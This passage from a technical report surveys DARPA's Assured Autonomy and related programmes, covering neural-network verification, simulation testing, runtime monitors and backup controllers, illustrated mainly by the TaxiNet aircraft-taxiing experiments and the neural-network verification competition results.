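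The missing scores are harder to excuse if, on the kinder reading, GARD's main achievement was to find out how well defences stand up to fair tests. Its most valuable product would then be the results for many defences from competing teams, all tested under the same attacks by someone other than the teams themselves. Even a long list of failures could have helped researchers decide which ideas to abandon. Instead they have the papers, in which each team chose its own attacks, datasets and baselines.

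## How did Assured Autonomy try to show that a learning machine is safe?

Assured Autonomy aimed for continual assurance, which depended on evidence that held only under certain conditions. The programme therefore needed methods to produce that evidence at design time, to detect during operation when those conditions might have failed, and to work out how much of the safety argument was still valid.

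### How DARPA divided the work

DARPA split the programme into four technical areas. Teams in the first developed design-time proofs and simulation tests. Teams in the second worked on monitors and on learning methods with built-in safety limits. The third area covered assurance cases that software could update during operation, and teams in the fourth supplied the vehicles. Neema planned a first phase of 18 months and two more of 15 months each. The teams would run demonstrations in simulation until the last phase, when they would use a physical vehicle.

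He also gave bidders example targets. A "dimension" here is one of the numbers needed to describe a machine's state, such as its speed or heading.

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System that design-time methods can handle | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
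| Computing overhead of monitors | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | One tenth as many | One hundredth | One thousandth |

Bidders were to propose their own measures along these lines, so the programme had no common score like GARD's. The target in the last row, the most ambitious, implies only 10 to 100 physical trials. Even 100 trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, so nearly all the confidence in a safety-critical machine would have to come from proofs, simulations and monitors.

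Neema's later slides, in ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), a panel at a University of Maryland research laboratory, list the main teams:

| Work | Teams |
|---|---|
| Formal verification | Collins Aerospace with Stanford, Vanderbilt, Pennsylvania, HRL Laboratories with Carnegie Mellon, Imperial College London |
| Simulation and test coverage | Berkeley, Vanderbilt, Collins with Minnesota |
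| Building monitors | Collins with the Kestrel Institute, Vanderbilt, DOLL, Galois |
| Monitoring in operation | Vanderbilt, Berkeley, Pennsylvania |
| Recovery from failures | DOLL, Galois, Collins |
| Assurance cases | SGT, Vanderbilt, Collins, Pennsylvania |
| Vehicles | Boeing (air), Northrop Grumman (underwater), an Army vehicle centre with HRL (ground) |

HRL's contract was worth up to $12.6 million, about six times SRI's share, and HigherGov reports that DARPA received 34 bids.

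The teams that supplied vehicles also set the challenge problems and tested the other teams' results on them. Neema had told bidders that no organisation could belong to both groups, but HRL appears in both, so DARPA seems to have relaxed the rule at least once.

### What a verifier can prove

Many neural networks are built largely from a simple unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

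ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A verifier checks a whole range of inputs at once, whereas testing even a million values would leave infinitely many unchecked. For example, suppose a network has one unit that calculates ReLU(2x − 1), where x can be any number from 0 to 1, and its output must never exceed 1.2. Over that range, 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1. The ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the output lies between 0 and 1. This proves that the network meets the requirement for every permitted x.

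Suppose the network has a second unit, ReLU(1 − 2x), and outputs the sum of the two. The second unit's output also lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives an upper limit of 2, and the proof fails. The requirement still holds, though, because the first unit is positive only when x is above ½ and the second only when x is below ½, which keeps the sum from exceeding 1. Adding the ranges ignores that both units depend on the same x. The verifier can account for this by treating the two halves of x's range as separate cases.

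Every unit whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases to check. Fifty such units give up to 2^50 cases, about a million billion, which would take a computer checking a million a second about 36 years. Networks that process camera images have many thousands of units.

Verifiers are therefore designed to avoid splitting where possible. Marabou, which researchers at Stanford helped to develop, turns the network and the requirement into equations and inequalities and searches for an input that breaks the requirement. It splits a unit into its two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. If it finishes, it returns a proof or a counterexample, but it may take too long to be useful.

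NNV, from Vanderbilt University, follows a whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer. It can do this exactly, or save time by replacing the true set of outputs with a simpler shape that contains it. If every output in that shape meets the requirement, so does the network. If some do not, the network may be unsafe, or the shape may just be too loose, as the upper limit of 2 was. Vanderbilt's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* set the goal of handling networks like VGG-16, an image classifier with more than 100 million weights, in under an hour.

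Another approach is to train a network so that it is easier to verify. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes a plan to build bounds of this kind into training, so that the finished network would be provably correct.

To prove that the car is safe, the verifier has to follow the control loop step by step, not just bound the network's output once. It starts with all the speeds and distances the car might have, bounds the brake commands the network might give, works out every speed and distance that could result a fraction of a second later, and repeats. If the bounds at one step are wider than necessary, the excess carries into the next, and after enough steps the bounds may include a crash that could never happen.

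### When nobody can write the requirement down

All these proofs need a requirement in mathematical form. Engineers can write one for a network that receives a distance and a speed and returns a brake command. They can require the command to be above some minimum if the distance is below a certain value at a certain speed. But they can't write one for a network that receives a camera image, a problem summarised in Neema's slides as "Data is the specification!" A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels is a list of 216,000 numbers, and nobody has a formula that picks out the lists that show a stopped car.

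One way around this is to prove a weaker guarantee, the same one that GARD's researchers sought. A verifier can take a photograph labelled by a person and show that no change to it within a set size alters the network's output. But this guarantee covers only images very close to photographs the developer already has. It usually won't cover a picture of the same road taken a second later, because the two images differ too much.

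The other way is to state the requirement in terms of the vehicle's position and assume that the network estimates that position well enough. Collins Aerospace and its partners did this with contracts, which are formal statements of what each component must deliver. Engineers can then prove that if the camera system is accurate to within a metre, the car stops in time. Even if the proof is sound, the evidence that the camera system is that accurate still comes from testing it on sample images.

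*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) gives an example of such an assumption failing. Its network estimated the distance to a stopped car in a driving simulator, with an average error of 0.56 metres on test images. In one run with heavier rain than in the training images, the error grew to almost 11 metres and the car crashed. A proof that assumed an error below one metre would still have been valid, but it would not have applied to that run.

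### Searching for failures in simulation

Where proof is out of reach, engineers can look for failures. A simulator keeps a record of where every object really is, so the requirement doesn't have to mention pixels. For a braking car, it can be a margin:

ρ = the smallest gap to the car ahead at any time during the run

If ρ stays above zero, the run was safe, and a smaller value means a closer call.

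Scenic, a programming language from the University of California, Berkeley, lets an engineer use a few lines to describe a family of scenes, such as a stopped car 80 to 120 metres ahead, turned by up to ten degrees, at any time of day. VerifAI, a toolkit from the same university, picks a scene from the family, runs the simulator, calculates the margin, and can use the result to choose the next scene. If a low sun cuts the margin from two metres to half a metre, the search tries more scenes with a low sun.

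A guided search can find failures that random testing would probably miss. If one scene in 10,000 leads to a crash, 1,000 random runs have less than a 10% chance of including one. But a guided search works best when the margin shrinks gradually on the way to a failure. If the car brakes well except behind a lorry with one particular advertisement on its doors, the results of other runs don't help the search find that failure.

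A search that finds no failures also doesn't show what would happen in the scenes it didn't run. Engineers usually judge how thorough software tests are by how much of the program's code the tests run. Neema's slides called such measures meaningless for learned components. A network does much the same arithmetic on every image, so one photograph can run almost all of its code. Teams at Berkeley and Minnesota worked on better measures of test coverage.

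A simulator may leave out a hazard. In Cai and Koutsoukos's tests, rain changed the camera's picture but not the car's physical behaviour, so no search in that simulator could have found a skid on a wet road.

### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

Vanderbilt's monitors used conformal anomaly detection, a statistical test of how unusual an input is compared with familiar data. The method has four steps:

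1. The developer divides the familiar images into a training set and a calibration set.
2. A second network learns from the training set to compress images and reconstruct them. An image's score is the difference between the original and its reconstruction, which is usually larger for unfamiliar images.
3. The developer records the scores of all n calibration images.
4. In operation, the monitor scores each new image and counts k, the number of calibration scores that are at least as high.

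The monitor then calculates a p-value:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

The formula comes from ranking the scores. Suppose the new image comes from the same source as the n calibration images, and the order in which they all arrived makes no difference. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all n + 1 scores. A score with k others above it is in place k + 1, and the chance that a familiar image would rank at least that high is (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 99 calibration scores, of which two are at least as high as the new one, p = 3/100.

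If the developer sets the threshold at 5%, the monitor reports this image as an anomaly. The chance of a false alarm on any one familiar image is then at most 5%, no matter how well the scoring network works. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) proves this bound for a related detector. The number of calibration images limits how strict the threshold can be. With 99 of them, p can never fall below 1%, so a monitor with a threshold below 1% would never raise an alarm.

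There is no matching guarantee about missed anomalies, because a poor scoring network may give unfamiliar images ordinary scores. A p-value of 3% means that about 3% of familiar images would look at least this strange, not that the machine has a 3% chance of being safe.

A camera that takes 20 images a second would produce about one false alarm every second at a 5% threshold, so the monitor has to combine several p-values. One rule starts with 1 and multiplies it by 1/(2√p) for each p-value p. For familiar images this factor averages 1, so the product does not tend to grow. Ten p-values of 0.03 multiply it by about 40,000, while ten of 0.5 divide it by 32. Cai and Koutsoukos averaged over a family of such rules and raised an alarm when the result became large. They took the p-values either from several reconstructions of one image or from several successive images.

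The researchers tested the monitor on 200 simulated approaches to a stopped car. In 92 of them the rain became heavier than in training, and the monitor detected every case. In the other 108 it gave at most two false alarms, depending on the settings. The average detection delay was 12 to 21 images, or about a second at most. These results may overstate the monitor's performance, because the researchers tuned the settings to keep the delay short, apparently on the same approaches, and because simulated rain affects the whole picture.

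Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* reported a harder test with airport photographs from Boeing. The monitor learned from images of aircraft and ground vehicles, and had to recognise people as something new. It scored about 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given a familiar image and an unfamiliar one chosen at random, the monitor rates the unfamiliar one as stranger about 85% of the time. This is useful, but an aircraft must not miss a person on a taxiway.

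The guarantee about false alarms also depends on assumptions that don't hold in driving. One is that the order of the images doesn't matter, but successive video images closely resemble each other. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledged this and argued that the assumption was reasonable over a short window. Even if the images were independent, p-values from the same calibration set would not be, because an unlucky set distorts them all. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, calculated that a standard test for combining p-values, which should give a false alarm 5% of the time, did so 20.5% of the time when there were three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs. With 99 calibration images, a camera taking 20 images a second would reach that point in 15 seconds. Vanderbilt combined its p-values differently and had 2,040 calibration images in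 the braking test, so the error there may have been much smaller.

A more basic problem is that an unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily unsafe. When Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 105 attacks that used lines painted on the road to mislead a car, the monitor detected all of them, but only 69 caused a crash. Lin, Dutta and colleagues made the same point in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), using a simulated cart that balances a pole. When they changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, the cart's movements often became very unlike those in training, but in many of these cases the controller still kept the pole upright.

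Lin and colleagues, some of them at institutions that had worked on Assured Autonomy, proposed predicting the safety margin directly. Their monitor forecasts where the vehicle will go and puts a range around the predicted margin. It widens the range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, so that the long-run share of misses settles at a chosen level, such as 10%. This guarantee doesn't assume that conditions stay the same. However, it covers only the long-run average, so the misses could all come in the few seconds before a crash. The method also assumes that the monitor has the exact positions of the vehicle and its obstacles, which the learned component is supposed to determine in a machine that relies on a camera.

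### Handing control to a simpler machine

An alarm helps only if the machine can do something safer in response. Several teams used a design called Simplex, in which a learned controller normally operates the vehicle and a simpler one serves as a backup. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system switches to the backup. A car's backup controller might only brake in a straight line, but engineers can analyse that behaviour completely.

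This design is attractive because nobody has to prove anything about the learned controller. INSTICC's *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, a set of slides on this approach, allows that controller to do anything. The switch repeatedly calculates which states the vehicle could reach next, and hands over to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the vehicle safe. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) relates the design to ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for keeping unmanned aircraft within safe limits when they contain software too complex to verify. Galois chose to write the monitors in Copilot, a language it had created with NASA.

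A monitor can correctly detect a problem but do so too late to prevent a crash. A car travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) that can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs v²/2a = 25²/16, or about 39 metres, to stop. If the monitor takes a second to detect the problem, the car covers another 25 metres first. The handover therefore works only if the problem starts at least 64 metres from the obstacle.

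The simple controller also needs reliable information. If it sets the brakes using the camera's estimate of distance, a failure of the camera system disables both controllers. A separate sensor such as radar would help. Some machines also have no simple safe action. An aircraft in flight can't stop the way a car usually can, so it has to keep flying and find somewhere to land.

False alarms can cause collisions, for example when a vehicle brakes hard on a motorway for no reason. Frequent false alarms also waste the learned controller, because a vehicle that spends half its time under simple control gains little from machine learning. Designers therefore have to balance the monitor's sensitivity against the vehicle's usefulness.

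### Updating the safety argument

The programme's third technical area was meant to combine all the available evidence into an up-to-date level of confidence in each safety claim. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, did this for an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer along a runway. Their software estimated the probability of the safety claim that the aircraft stays within two metres of the centreline, using the camera image, the network's outputs and a monitor for unusual images. It could also forecast this probability about two seconds ahead.

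A simplified case with invented numbers shows how a monitor's reading changes the confidence. Suppose that the aircraft is outside the two-metre limit 2% of the time, and that the monitor gives an alarm for 60% of images when it is outside and 5% when it is inside. After one alarm, the probability of being outside is

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.20

A second, independent alarm raises the probability to about 0.75. But if one shadow on the runway caused both alarms, the second adds almost no evidence, and counting it as new would stop the aircraft needlessly. Asaadi and colleagues therefore built a model that links the aircraft's position at each moment to its position just before.

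The researchers decided that the claim no longer held once the probability of being outside reached 30%. The system then used its confidence in the claim to command the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. They set the threshold with the help of engineers' judgement, because mathematics alone can't determine the right balance between running off the runway and stopping too often.

How such a model represents uncertainty also matters. Asaadi and colleagues divided the runway's width into nine strips, seven of them within the limit, and designed the model to spread its probability evenly over the possible positions when the data were unlike anything it had been built on. If each strip gets an equal share, the probability of being outside the limit is 2/9, or 22%. That is below the threshold, so the claim would stand even though the model's output gave no information about where the aircraft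 was. The probability alone would not reveal this problem, though the rules for slowing down may have covered it.

Vanderbilt's researchers took a related approach to risk, which Ramakrishna describes in *Designing Safe Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*. Engineers first draw a diagram of each hazard, the events that could lead to it and the barriers that should prevent it, and give each link a probability. While the system is operating, alarms change the estimated risk, which then informs both the assurance case and the choice of controller.

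A long safe record is a problem for all such calculations, because the estimated risk stays low even after a new violation. After 10,000 periods without a violation, an ordinary statistical estimate of the violation rate might be one in 10,000, and a single violation would raise it only to about two in 10,000. This is reasonable if conditions have stayed the same, but the violation may be the first sign that they have changed. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses a rule that builds confidence while there are no violations and cuts it promptly after one. The machine responds faster, but its "confidence" is no longer an exact probability.

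No updating rule can add a hazard that the engineers left out. Asaadi and colleagues treated obstacles on the runway as a separate safety concern and did not model them, so confidence in the centreline claim could be high even if an obstacle was on the runway. Only the numbers changed during a mission, and the team expected people to revise the written argument between missions.

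## What did Assured Autonomy's experiments show?

Several Assured Autonomy teams tried their methods on the same system, so their results can be used to judge what the methods achieve together. Boeing supplied the system, TaxiNet, an experimental one for steering an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway ahead, and a neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A hand-written controller then uses these estimates to calculate the steering. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

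### Searching for failures

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used the Berkeley tools VerifAI and Scenic to test TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had trained the network on, so they did not know where to look for gaps. The published figures come from a second round of experiments, which the researchers ran on a version they had trained themselves.

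Each run lasted 30 seconds and began at a random time between 6 am and 6 pm, in random weather, with the aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. Because the aircraft could start well outside Boeing's limit, the researchers relaxed the requirement, giving it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the line, after which it had to stay there.

TaxiNet did this in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. Random sampling was enough to find failures this common, but explaining them was harder.

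The researchers plotted performance against each condition in turn. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off completely about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the painted markings. Surprisingly, it did worse on clear afternoons, when the runway was brightly lit, than under dark cloud. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. When they repeated the clear-weather tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared.

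They also replayed the failed runs with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates. The controller then met the requirement every time, so the network had caused all the failures.

Fremont and colleagues next retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the number of images the same.

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the relaxed requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
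| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes from the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Better-chosen images therefore accounted for most of the improvement. But the last version still usually strayed several metres at the intersection and did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Trying to fix a single weakness could also make a network worse. When the researchers further trained the network that had learned from random scenes on extra intersection images, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%.

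Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a simple prototype not meant for deployment. The rate is not an estimate of how often TaxiNet would fail in service, since few aircraft begin taxiing 30 degrees off course. The retrained networks also had an advantage because their training and test images came from much the same simulated scenes. Both sets of images would lack any hazard that the researchers had not simulated.

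Tyre marks were one such hazard. Fremont and colleagues tried adding a tyre mark to the simulated runway, but dropped it because it made almost no difference. A year later, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) found in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* that long stretches of skid marks could send the aircraft off the runway. The two groups shared some members and used the same simulator, but may have tested different versions of the network.

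To build a runtime monitor, Torfah and colleagues ran 500 simulations and fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict when the aircraft was about to stray. Their first monitor used only the time, the weather and the starting position. It raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, so it had detected the shadow problem without any direct information about shadows. The aircraft still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along, where skid marks covered the centreline. A second monitor also received information about skid marks. After ten time steps on a stretch with skid marks, it switched control to a backup that imitated a human driver, then switched back once the aircraft was past.

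The researchers designed the monitors to err towards false alarms rather than missed problems. They illustrated the results with example runs rather than error rates. On a real runway, such a monitor would also need to detect skid marks without relying on the network it is checking.

### Proving that the aircraft stays on the runway

A search can't rule out failures in scenes it did not cover. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) attempted a proof for the same taxiing task in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. The researchers were at Stanford, which was on Collins Aerospace's Assured Autonomy team, but NASA and the National Science Foundation paid for this study.

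Since nobody has a formula for runway images, they trained a second network, a generator, to draw the image for a given position. The generator's four inputs are the distance from the centreline, the heading, and two numbers that vary details such as how much of a painted dash is visible. Feeding its output into the steering network gives a combined network with four inputs, which is small enough for a verifier to analyse.

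The aircraft's motion follows two equations. If p is its distance from the centreline, θ its heading, v its speed, L the distance between its front and back wheels, and φ the steering angle, then after a short time Δt

new p = p + v·Δt·sin θ

new θ = θ + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ

The proof has four steps:

1. Divide all the positions and headings into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Each of the 16,384 cells covers about 17 centimetres and half a degree.
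2. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angles that the combined network could produce.
3. Use the equations to find every cell the aircraft could reach next.
4. Repeat, and check whether any path leads off the runway.

The proof succeeded for an aircraft starting anywhere between the runway's edges with a heading reasonably close to the centreline's. If the heading was within 10 degrees of the centreline's, the aircraft would be in a small region near the centre after 16 seconds and would stay there. The result was inconclusive for an aircraft that started near the edge and pointed outwards, which probably could not have turned in time.

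This guarantee covers the whole steering loop, so it is much stronger than a guarantee that small changes to one photograph won't change the output. But it applies only to images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured how far each of their 10,000 training images was from the nearest image the generator could produce. The generator they used came fairly close but didn't match the images exactly, and they had to exclude extreme values of its two extra inputs because those values produced images with defects. The comparison also can't reveal hazards that are missing from the training images, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

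The network was also much easier to verify than most that work with cameras, because its input was so small. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that it read grey images of 8 by 16 pixels (128 numbers), shrunk from colour images of 216,000 numbers. The approach is still in use, however. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still used the taxiing task to check how realistic its generated images were, but for verification it used emergency braking by a car, which it describes as the benchmark that remains open.

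### Stopping when the network is wrong

The Collins Aerospace team, led by Darren Cofer, assumed that the network would sometimes fail and tried to keep the aircraft safe when it did. Their system estimated the distance from the centreline in three other ways:

- GPS measures the aircraft's velocity, and software adds up the sideways movement.
- Conventional image-processing software looks for the painted line.
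- Inertial sensors measure acceleration, from which software calculates the change in position.

The system used whichever estimate had the highest confidence. Inertial sensing was the last resort because its errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

If the chosen estimate showed that the aircraft was straying, or soon would be, the system issued a command to slow down or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and allows time for the network to recover and the monitors' confidence to increase, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops. Another monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, which helped determine when the network could resume normal control. Collins used a formal specification to generate the software that selected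 monitors and commands, with a proof that the software was correct.

To test the design, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In the published runs, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins did not give the number of runs, the success rate or the number of needless stops, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

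It also helped that conventional methods exist for taxiing. If GPS and line-detection software are good enough to check the network's estimate, they may be good enough to steer the aircraft without it. Collins similarly questioned whether engineers could always build monitors and backups that were simpler to verify than the learned component. They may well be unable to do so for a network that recognises people on a taxiway.

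### What the taxiing studies add up to

Together, these studies contain the parts of the safety argument that Neema proposed in 2017. A search finds the conditions in which the network works, a proof covers its behaviour in those conditions, a monitor detects when they no longer hold, and a backup stops the aircraft.

However, these results come from different systems. Katz and colleagues proved their result for a network that read tiny grey images from one stretch of runway, while Fremont and colleagues reported failure rates for TaxiNet in widely varying conditions. Collins tested its monitors on networks that it had deliberately spoiled.

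The most important omission is the monitors' error rates. With the best retrained version of TaxiNet, the aircraft left the runway in 0.5% of runs. If a monitor caught 99% of those failures, the aircraft would leave the runway once in 20,000 runs; if it caught 90%, once in 2,000. This calculation assumes that the monitor is equally good at catching every kind of failure. But at the runway intersection, where the markings disappear, software that looks for a painted line would probably fail along with the network.

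### The other vehicles

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) summarised the first 18 months. On a small test aircraft, the tools detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered round it. They also detected when something obscured the camera, and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. DARPA concluded that the technologies could provably enhance safety, but gave no figures. Fremont and colleagues published their 14% failure rate four months later. Both findings can be true, because a system can improve greatly and still be unsafe.

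HRL Laboratories worked on a military off-road vehicle, the Polaris MRZR. It looked for situations in which the learned components might misbehave and confirmed in simulation that these situations led to unsafe behaviour. On the real vehicle, a learned component used laser measurements to separate the ground from obstacles. DARPA reported that HRL had verified this component mathematically and that it performed significantly better than a baseline, but again gave no numbers.

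Northrop Grumman's underwater vehicle inspected a structure on the seabed without a map, using learned components and assurance tools from Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania. DARPA said the vehicle needed much less time and energy than usual and completed in one mission work that typically takes several. This is evidence that learning made the vehicle more useful, but little evidence that the assurance tools made it safer. Koutsoukos presented examples in which Vanderbilt's underwater vehicle avoided an obstacle and lost track of a pipeline, but gave no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay for either. The figures for Vanderbilt's monitors come from simulated cars and airport photographs.

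Neema said the second phase would concentrate on larger systems, more kinds of hazard and changing environments. One new task was to keep an aircraft clear of others in flight. Cofer's slides, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), described a design in which a neural network and a conventional planner each propose a route. Software predicts where each route would take the aircraft and where the other aircraft will go, and selects a plan.

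Collins also used Marabou to examine a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it also found a dangerous exception, in which the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. This is probably the programme's clearest example of what formal verification is good for. The network took in a few numbers rather than an image, so engineers could write down what it should do.

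### What became of the tools

Researchers compare verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In a typical problem, a verifier must determine whether any change to an image within a set limit alters the label a network gives it. A verifier earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one.

The competition is growing. In 2025, eight teams took part on 25 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools on 30 sets, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

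Vanderbilt still develops NNV, which came fifth in 2026. The latest version also handles video and networks whose weights may vary slightly. Vanderbilt's new tool n2v, which reimplements NNV in Python, came eighth, one place above a deliberately minimal tool that its developer entered as a baseline. Marabou was not among the entries.

α,β-CROWN won. It came from a team led at the University of Illinois, which was not one of Assured Autonomy's main teams. Second place went to a tool that researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant. NNV's position may be partly due to its hardware, because nearly all its methods run on ordinary processors, while α,β-CROWN uses graphics chips that do many calculations at once.

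The 2026 organisers also tightened the rules on rounding. A verifier may use exact numbers, but a computer running the network rounds them. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking a claimed failure, so the judges could in principle accept both one tool's proof that a network met a requirement and another tool's counterexample. The new rules largely prevent this, but an answer very close to the limit can still depend on which software runs the network. An engineer who relies on such a proof should therefore leave some margin.

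In April 2023, Collins completed a report under a contract with EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. The report proposed using formal methods to meet some of EASA's objectives for machine learning. Its worked example was a network that estimates how much longer a piece of equipment will last. Cofer named NNV, Marabou and α,β-CROWN among the tools that might help.

But he expected progress to start with simple networks, and thought they might be approved even for the most critical functions if their inputs were a few well-defined sensor readings. Complex networks, including those that process images, could not yet meet the requirements. The programme's tools had therefore become most useful to regulators for simple networks, where the need was least urgent because conventional software can often do the same job.

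Engineering software has also begun to include such verifiers. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a guide for a 2026 release, demonstrates the method on small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid each other. Such software makes verification easier for manufacturers to try, but the example uses α,β-CROWN rather than a tool from Assured Autonomy.

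### How far the methods are from frontier models

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, which has 138 million weights and which Vanderbilt had targeted earlier. The problems had an average time limit of 20 minutes, and their inclusion does not mean that any tool solved them.

Developers of frontier models rarely disclose how large the models are, but OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. Language models also use a design called the transformer, which is hard to verify. The image-classifying transformers in the competition had at most 76,000 weights, so GPT-3 was more than two million times larger.

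The number of weights is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. One set in the competition included networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, and a verifier can divide the possible values of two inputs into small regions, as Katz and colleagues divided the runway. A language model may receive thousands of words, and there is no comparable way to divide up everything people might write.

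These tools therefore look very unlikely to produce a proof about the whole behaviour of a frontier model. Faster computers would not be enough, because nobody has a formula for "does not help to build a weapon". Katz and colleagues had no formula for runway images and used a generator with four inputs instead, but four numbers can't describe the range of possible conversations.

The gap matters less for the programme's other methods. Fremont and colleagues found TaxiNet's failures by running it, without analysing its weights. This kind of search can work on a network of any size if researchers can run it enough times and measure failure automatically. Runtime monitors do not need a proof about the network either, but they need an independent way to check its behaviour and a safe response when it goes wrong. NNV's developers have added a statistical method that can handle larger networks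 but offers only probabilistic guarantees. Formal proof could still be useful for small pieces of software around a large model, such as the part that decides whether an action may go ahead. Collins used it this way for the software that chose when to slow or stop the aircraft.

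## What has DARPA changed in its later AI programmes?

Neither GARD nor Assured Autonomy produced a general way to guarantee how a learned model will behave. Three later programmes, ANSR, CLARA and AIQ, seek a better basis for such guarantees. DARPA designed two others, SABER and AIxCC, around machines and software that people already use or soon will. AIxCC offers the most evidence because it has finished and DARPA has published the results.

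### Building logic into a learned model

ANSR and CLARA combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit rules. People can read a rule such as "give way to ambulances", and a computer can prove that a decision follows from it, while a neural network can learn to recognise the ambulance.

ANSR's hypothesis is that a hybrid of neural learning and symbolic reasoning can cope with the real world and still be checked. According to SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, part of ANSR's definition of a trustworthy system is that it withstands both deliberate attacks and the changes that someone who knows its field would expect. ANSR's measure of success therefore covers GARD's problem and much of Assured Autonomy's. In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), programme manager Alvaro Velasquez described trust as confidence that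 a system can perform an "underspecified task". Assured Autonomy had a similar difficulty with camera images, for which nobody could write a full requirement.

DARPA announced the teams in September 2023. The work was divided among four teams and into three phases, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Names Teams to Undertake Artificial Intelligence Assurance Projects*. SRI said its funding was $5.4 million, well over twice the amount it received for its Assured Autonomy project.

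CLARA, which DARPA opened to proposals in February 2026, requires teams to make logic part of how a model learns and reaches its answers, so that each answer comes with a proof a person can follow. On the programme's web page, DARPA criticised the usual industry approach of attaching a reasoning tool to a language model. For example, if a language model plans deliveries and a separate program checks each plan against a company's rules, the checker can reject a bad plan but can't explain why the model proposed it.

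Combining logic with probability can take an impossible amount of computation. Programme manager Benjamin Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, a presentation to bidders, gave an example with 600 statements that may each be true or false. There are 2^600 combinations, more than 10^180, and in general a system needs a probability for each one. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only

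60 × 2^10 = 61,440

probabilities. The saving depends on the groups really being independent. One faulty sensor could make statements in many groups wrong at once, and a system that ignored this would be far too confident. DARPA expects the teams to learn such structure from data where they don't know it in advance.

The targets are demanding:

| Measure | Phase 1 (15 months) | Phase 2 (9 months) |
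|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every answer fully verifiable | Every answer fully verifiable |
| Error rate | No higher than the best existing system's | No higher than the best existing system's |
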